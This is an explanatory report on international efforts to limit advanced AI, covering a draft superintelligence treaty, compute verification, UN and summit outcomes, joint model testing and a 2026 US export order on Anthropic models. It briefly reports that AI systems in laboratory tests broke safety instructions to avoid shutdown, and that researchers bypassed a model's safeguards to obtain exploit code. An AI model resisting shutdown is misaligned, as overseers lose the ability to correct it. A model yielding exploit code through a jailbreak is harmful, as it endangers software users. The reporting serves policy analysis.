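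The organisers gave examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or on releasing systems that copy themselves without human approval, but let governments choose the lines. This made it easier for people with different worries to sign, though the hardest part of the negotiation still had to be done. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

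A month later the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Andrew Yao, who had helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statement soon had tens of thousands of signatures, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

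Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, this ban had no end date. Those who wanted to lift it would have to show that superintelligence was safe. But the statement, which was about thirty words long, did not explain how a government would recognise a superintelligence project or know that a rival had stopped.

### A draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on what developers would need to build superintelligence, mainly chips, large training runs and better algorithms. It limits these inputs because nobody can yet write a reliable test for superintelligence into a treaty. The four authors, who all work at MIRI, drafted the agreement as a treaty with fifteen articles and accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign it.

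Under Articles I and II, states promise not to build superintelligence or allow anyone in their territory to do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely wait for an AI to demonstrate that capability, so they would treat any unauthorised project that exceeded the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

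Article III puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body coordinates the checks. Its director can change a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Article IV contains the limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
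| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would apply to training runs above a hundredth of the computing power at which Biden's order required companies to report a run. It would have prevented DeepSeek from training V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025. The technical body could permit larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

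Article V would require owners to house any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility that the government has declared. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would retain ownership of their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making these chips. Article VII would let inspectors check what the chips are doing and switch off any whose use they could not verify.

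Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allow training across scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Under Article IX, each state would enforce the restrictions through a national agency, while American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

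Article X protects whistleblowers, with asylum if they need it, and allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. The host must open a suspected site within 24 hours. The draft otherwise assumes very little trust, but it has a serious weakness here. The Council has to approve every such inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own spies and satellites.

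Article XI gives a state accused of a violation five days to explain itself. If there is credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, Article XII lets members respond with sanctions and then, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities. Members could also take these measures against states outside the agreement, which they would already refuse to supply with AI chips. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but non-members do not. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these precedents are of little use for judging an attack on a country that does.

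The remaining articles cover tests of new models, a review every three years, and withdrawal. The states could also approach the agreement in stages. In the paper's example, Washington and Beijing begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up secure lines of communication, tell each other about data centres and large training runs, and test verification methods. They accept binding limits with checks, level 6 of the seven-level scale, only after these steps.

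### How long an illegal training run would take

The cluster and training limits should work together. A cluster too small to register should also be too slow to complete a banned run. To find out whether it is, divide the training limit by the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each chip and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, and 50% is a realistic but optimistic share. For a cluster at the registration limit:

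10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast. The table applies the same calculation to larger clusters.

| Cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 16-bit | 15 days | 4 years |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit | 7 days | 2 years |
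| Ten such clusters working together, 8-bit | 18 hours | 73 days |
| 10,000 H100s, 8-bit | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

A single unregistered cluster would therefore be of little use for an illegal run. The danger comes from one large hidden site, or from several hidden clusters working together, which the draft forbids but inspectors might not notice. The last row also shows that occasional visits would not be enough even for a registered data centre, since the operator could complete a banned run between them.

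Algorithmic progress would weaken the limits even if nobody cheated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. A training run of 10²² FLOP would therefore match a current 10²⁴ run after about four years at the slowest rate, or less than 14 months at the fastest. Developers could then reach that capability without approval, in a week or two on unregistered chips.

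The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would restrict research too. They also worry that a single advance could suddenly reduce the computing power required, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, did by a factor of about seven.

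### Could a state hide its chips?

The most obvious way to cheat is to keep some chips secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals for controlling AI chips and found that the proposals focus mostly on monitoring declared data centres, although enforcement would fail first elsewhere. They think inspectors could handle declared chips and new ones, if only because inspectors could shut down a data centre or stop a factory when other checks failed. Tracking new chips looks practical because so few companies make the essential components. This assessment covers the technology, not whether governments would let the inspectors in.

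Chips already hidden are much harder to find. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones. The draft's registration threshold is more than 600 times lower. A site just small enough to avoid detection could complete a banned training run in little more than a day.

Sales records can help locate chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but could match only 15% of the total to particular facilities. Epoch AI was using public information to look for large sites, and governments could also use police powers, spies and informers. With these, governments would probably find most large clusters, but not every set of 17 chips.

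Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. They could fit slow connections between chips, because training usually needs much faster ones than running a finished model does. They could also ask the operator to declare each computation, and then rerun a sample themselves to compare the results. Each side may fear that the other has tampered with the monitoring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. Inspectors would need further methods to decide from these raw records whether the activity was legal.

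*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would include destroying sample chips to examine them and watching continuously for deception, are not yet feasible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the best monitoring devices built into chips are two to five years away, and until then would keep inspectors permanently on site or switch the chips off.

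*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that an auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre, or ask a customer at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip. The United States could use such checks against smuggling now and learn which of them might work in a treaty. But China might be less willing to accept methods that Washington had developed to enforce export controls against it.

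Delay makes a halt harder to verify. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so if a company trains a dangerous model before states reach an agreement, inspectors will have to watch much smaller clusters. Barnett argues that deleting the model would not solve this, because its owner could never prove that no copy remained. Even the largest open-weight models are only about a terabyte in size and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

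### Could a state hide its research?

Research needs even less equipment than illegal training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the draft's registration limit, so a secret group could do much of the same work on chips that nobody has to declare.

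A secret group would find it harder to use the results. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and a large test needs chips that inspectors are probably watching. If inspectors reviewed the code for every substantial training run, they could spot a method that no one had published or approved. This would stop the group from using a declared data centre, but not from using a hidden one.

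Scher lists 28 ways to enforce research restrictions. The simplest rely on interviews and informers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI, so governments could interview many of them and notice if several disappeared into a secret project. They could also pay informers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Governments could start on these measures immediately. Software that reads a company's code and reports only violations would protect the company's secrets better, but it needs more development, and inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had fooled it.

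Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Most researchers and investors want to stay within the law. A government's own criminal law would not deter it from running a secret programme, though, and its researchers might believe they were protecting their country. The Soviet Union ran a banned biological weapons programme far larger than an illicit AI research group would need to be.

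Methods that focus on people will also become less effective as AI takes over research. An AI system can't defect, and its operators can copy it at will. A secret project now needs chips and rare experts, but in future it might need only chips, so Scher considers hidden data centres the most difficult problem.

### Power and lost benefits

An authority that tracks chips, reads code and questions scientists could easily abuse its position. Scher warns that a government might use these powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. But Scher and colleagues argue that the race carries a greater risk of tyranny. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already keep inspectors in nuclear power plants and restrict what scientists may publish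 about nuclear weapons.

This reply is strong if superintelligence is near. People who think it is decades away, or impossible, would see a definite increase in state power now to guard against a speculative danger later. Safeguards such as published rules, narrow legal powers and courts would reduce the risk from that power, but China and the United States would not apply them in the same way.

The draft would also concentrate power in the United States and China. Each could veto any decision, and other members would get a vote on the Council only if both agreed to admit them. A middle power that has spent years pursuing sovereign AI might reasonably ask for a seat before accepting foreign inspectors. If it refused to join, it would lose its legal supply of chips and might face an attack. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, and would offer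 them security and access to AI infrastructure.

A halt would cost money, and perhaps some people would die who could have been saved, since more capable AI might speed up medicine and science. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful capabilities and the American lead. They would keep existing models and allow specialised systems, which would preserve part of the benefit. They mainly argue that a 10% risk of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most put the chance lower, and someone who thinks it is 0.1% could reasonably prefer to continue with better safeguards.

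Some people who agree that the danger is real would still choose a short pause, during which AI systems could help work out how to control their successors. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, because early systems might not be good enough at the work and more capable ones might not be safe to trust with it. They want a halt that could last for decades but that governments could end sooner.

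### How the agreement would end

States that agree to limit AI until it is safe need a way to decide when it is. Finke looked for one in earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies what would count as success. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

Finke considers the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted detailed numerical limits on their nuclear forces, with elaborate inspections. The treaty lasted 15 years, and the parties could extend it by five. Either could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

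| Agreement | Duration | Notice required to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | Two years | Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, extendable by five | Six months | It expired in 2009, and New START followed |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, extendable by up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
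| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | 12 months, and the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters | Not adopted |
| Finke's proposal | Five years, extendable by two | Four months | Not adopted |

The comparison with START works better for inspection than for the limit itself. START's ceiling of 6,000 warheads meant much the same throughout the treaty, whereas a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow more capable AI every year that algorithms improved. States would therefore have to keep adjusting the limit, lowering it if algorithms kept improving and raising it if research made AI safer.

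Finke compares several conditions for raising the limit. A fixed date is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is much more relevant, but experts may disagree about how much is enough, and companies would press for a lenient standard. A period without AI accidents proves little, because the limit may have prevented them. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. If states could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse.

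The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly begins to catch up. But the same terms would also suit a member that plans to race. It would keep its chips, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s could pass the old training limit about a day after the notice period ended. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by making a departing state surrender or disable its chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Few governments would accept that, and Finke warns that a state with no tolerable way to leave is more likely to cheat.

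## February to July 2026: what the summits and the United Nations produced

Between February and July 2026, governments held a fourth AI summit in New Delhi, appointed a United Nations scientific panel, opened a UN dialogue in Geneva, and founded an organisation in Shanghai that China had proposed. These forums had much smaller aims than the treaties researchers were drafting, which would ban large training runs. The forums involved far more countries than the meeting at Bletchley, but none produced a limit on advanced AI.

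### New Delhi: a declaration about access

The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February and was the first in the series held in a developing country. It attracted hundreds of thousands of people and representatives of more than 100 countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026).

The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers seven themes: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Under most of them, the signatories only "take note of" something voluntary, such as a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of successful projects for others to copy, or a set of principles for retraining workers. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety".

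The New Delhi text is mostly about who gets to use AI and what they can do with it. Its passage on security comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley, where governments warned of catastrophic harm and agreed to study it together. The passage calls a better understanding of "potential security aspects" important and recognises the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of testing tools and best practices. The text belongs at level 2 (shared principles) of the seven-level scale.

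Both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. It had 88 endorsers when it came out on 21 February, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three more countries had joined by 24 February, according to ANI's *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* (2026). India's official list now contains 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

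The United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. The American change of mind is easy to understand, since the New Delhi declaration endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" and respect for national sovereignty. The British change is harder to explain, because the declaration does no more than the Paris one to address the UK's complaints about global governance and national security. This suggests that the British government had other reasons for refusing in Paris, or had lowered its expectations of summits.

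The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Évian in June and invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with its leaders. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. The leaders also discussed sharing information about AI incidents. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, although officials had updated it in May.

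### The second International AI Safety Report

Two weeks before the New Delhi summit, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Like the first edition, it reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. About 30 countries and international organisations backed the report, including China, the United Kingdom and the EU. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. Backing the report does not oblige a government to act on its findings.

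The report can still influence governments that would not negotiate with each other. It divides the risks of AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as disruption to jobs. Participants in a private discussion in July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. The speakers are anonymous, so it is hard to assess how much influence the report had in China. California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on the report.

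Like joint testing, a shared report could bring rivals' estimates of the danger closer, but neither rival could learn from it whether the other was holding back. Participants in the July discussion also complained that outsiders see little of how the leading laboratories manage risk internally, which limits what any such report can cover.

### The UN creates a scientific panel

The UN process began with two General Assembly resolutions in 2024, both of which passed without a vote. The United States proposed the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China proposed the second, in July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither covered military AI or legally bound any state, so both belong at level 2.

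In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. They settled the details by consensus in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. It must review existing research every year but may not tell governments what policies to adopt. The United States and China each have two nationals on the panel. Its members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, as co-chairs.

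The consensus ended when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions. The United Kingdom asked the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreement, and China wanted it to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

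The American delegate warned the UN against trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition, although the panel has no power to regulate. Nine days later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. It was apparently willing to sign a vague statement of aims, but not to support a permanent body whose findings it could not control.

The panel first met in March and published its first assessment on 1 July. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is much more direct about danger than the governments were in New Delhi. It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing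 its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which, by the time governments have good evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act.

The report represents a broad consensus, though members need not agree with every point. It contains no policy recommendations, because the co-chairs thought these would politicise the panel's work. At the launch, however, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)).

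Participants in the July discussion thought the UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report were helping governments converge on the same list of risks. But Bengio chairs one of the groups that wrote them and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. The UN panel may add more through its membership, since the General Assembly appointed it and its experts come from every region. Both reports are shared evidence, which is level 3.

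### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, had hoped it would be "AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported, a reference to the signing of the UN Charter in that city in 1945. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and the more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

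The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This makes sense, because few governments have a leading AI company to restrain and many lack computing power and trained staff.

The main written result was a summary by the two co-chairs, which is weaker than a declaration because states did not sign it. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

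- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Developers and governments must protect human rights, especially those of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

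None of the four mentions tests of advanced models, thresholds of severe risk or loss of control. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the summary, including bans on social scoring and on AI that increases the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*). The areas of convergence contain no red lines. The Dialogue was therefore level 1 (talks).

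The UN has since scheduled a second meeting for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to co-chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel plans short reports on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of existing governance measures. In September the Security Council also heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

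### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation. It is not part of the UN, although Guterres attended the signing. Besides China, the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Cuba.

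China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organisation's official purpose is to promote cooperation and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Chinese state media put more emphasis on development. CGTN (2026) presents the organisation as a response to developing countries' demands to narrow the digital divide, and as a platform for cooperation on innovation. These aims resemble those of the New Delhi Declaration. Although its founding document is a treaty, the organisation's announced aims include neither limits on AI nor inspections, so for now it also belongs at level 2.

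Outside observers mostly interpret WAICO as part of China's competition with the United States. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) interprets it as a sign of ambition to lead in global standards and infrastructure. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises Chinese commentary that presents WAICO as an open organisation for development, in contrast to an American approach based on export controls. In the July discussion, a week after the signing, some participants called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments and noted that no Western country had joined.

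They also said that few African countries had taken part, but ten of the 29 founders are African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. A founding member can help shape the organisation from the start, and joining doesn't commit it to one side. Kazakhstan, for example, is also in the American-led Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its June summit.

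### Allies test models together

The AI safety institutes took on narrower, more technical work. Their network, which China has never joined, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as members.

For their first joint test, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They recorded how they ran each test and used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that this let them compare methods as well as scores.

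They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques companies use to make a model cheaper to run. If a treaty banned models above a certain score, two honest laboratories could therefore disagree about whether the same model was legal. For such a limit to work, states would first have to agree on the details of the test.

The exercise was also much easier than testing under a treaty would be. The subjects tested were harmless, anyone could download the model, and the testers came from friendly countries. The exercise therefore doesn't show whether governments could jointly test a secret model for knowledge of biological weapons, or whether the United States and China could test any model together.

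A second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, published that July, dealt with AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks using software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute lists nine participants in the third exercise, not including the United States.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name fits the network's joint tests, which had mainly been about how to measure, but it also makes the network sound less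 like a step towards limits on AI. The members have since met in Seoul and published a guide to best practice in testing (UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*).

China has started a similar effort. In July 2026, at another meeting in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for testing models. If the two efforts develop separately, American and Chinese officials could get different measurements of the same danger.

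### Money, staff and levels of cooperation

| Outcome | Participants | Money and staff | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | 90 states, the EU and a UN fund | None of its own | 2 |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | About 30 countries and organisations | Over 100 experts; secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute | 3 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | Gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, amounts not given; 21 named support staff | 3 |
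| UN Global Dialogue | 163 countries | Support from the UN's digital office | 1 |
| WAICO | 29 founding states | Headquarters in Shanghai; no budget announced at the signing | 2 |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Mostly staff of the members' own institutes; over $11 million for research on AI-generated content, announced in 2024 by members and foundations | 3 |

The published sums are tiny compared with national AI programmes. The UN panel acknowledges that it could not have done its work without its donors, and nine of its 21 support staff are rapporteurs from other parts of the UN. Relying on donations could make it hard for the panel to plan several years ahead, or to continue if a donor lost interest. At the New Delhi summit, Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, which is less than half of what South Korea alone budgeted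 for AI in 2026.

### Do weak forums help?

Supporters of wide forums argue that states need practice in working together before they can accept demanding commitments. Officials get to know one another, learn the same terms and find out what other governments fear. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are disappearing. Some participants in the July discussion thought it was the first real chance for developing countries to influence how the world governs AI. Those countries do not build the most advanced systems, but they would live with the consequences of an accident or a bad treaty.

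The network of institutes is the best recent evidence for this view. In Seoul, ministers and leaders promised only to develop such a network, but within six months its members were testing a model together. An older example is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study damage to the ozone layer but set no limits on the chemicals that caused it. Two years later, they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol.

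However, the companies that made ozone-depleting chemicals could develop substitutes, and no government expected the chemicals to give it a military advantage. Climate change may be a closer comparison. States adopted a framework convention in 1992 and have met almost every year since, while global emissions have continued to rise. Advanced AI has few producers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did, but like fossil fuels it is valuable throughout the economy and hard to replace.

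Critics worry that weak forums replace action, because leaders can take credit for signing an agreement without changing anything at home. It is hard to show that the UN process has had this effect. The United States and China agreed to begin their own talks on AI in May 2026, while preparations for Geneva were under way. No stronger agreement seems to have been available for the UN process to displace.

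The summit record supports a narrower criticism, that the subject moved away from risk as organisers attracted more signatures. Ministers in Seoul promised thresholds for severe risk, the Paris declaration left them out, and the New Delhi text does not contain the word "risk". A forum that needs the consent of 90 states will tend to drop whatever its most reluctant members dislike. Widening the forum also brings in governments that reasonably care more about access to AI than about limits on it.

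The scientific panels have avoided most of this pressure because their members don't need governments to approve each finding. Their reports may be the most useful product of the wide forums, if governments with the power to act on the evidence read them. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, declined to back one report and voted against the panel that wrote the other. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

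The Dialogue may not last long enough for many habits to form. The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel until February 2029 but has so far authorised only one more Dialogue meeting, in New York.

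## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign users and allies reconsider

On 12 June 2026, while diplomats were preparing for the Geneva Dialogue, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and America's allies lost access overnight to one of the most capable AI models on sale. The order lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

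### From release to recall in three days

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its best models to find and fix flaws in important software. According to InfoQ (2026), Mythos had already found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

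Institutions outside the United States wanted the same help. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported in April that British financial institutions would soon get Mythos Preview, an early version of the model. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

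The order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to Fable 5 for everyone. Its other models remained available, which reduced the disruption for customers who could go back to an older one.

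Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and also restored access for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model to a small group of customers. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen these customers.

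The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to look for and address security risks, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Foreign institutions that wanted Mythos 5 for defence still had to wait, because Anthropic was negotiating with the US government about when its international partners could have it.

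### The security reason

Commerce did not publish its order, so most of what outsiders know about the danger comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing it down. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested could also write the exploit code. If these results are right, foreign hackers could already get everything the order withheld from other sources.

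The government had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities. Officials could not yet know whether Amazon's narrow method would lead to a broader one. But that risk was a reason to stop everyone from using the model while specialists investigated. The order applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same method.

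Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. The company says specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* mentions speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this dispute influenced the order, and the White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on sale as soon as possible.

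### How an "is-informed" letter works

Commerce usually controls exports by publishing a rule that lists the restricted products and destinations and applies to every exporter. It can also send a private "is-informed" letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use, even if no published rule requires one. Commerce has often sent such letters to American companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China. According to Just Security, the letters often come before a broader public rule.

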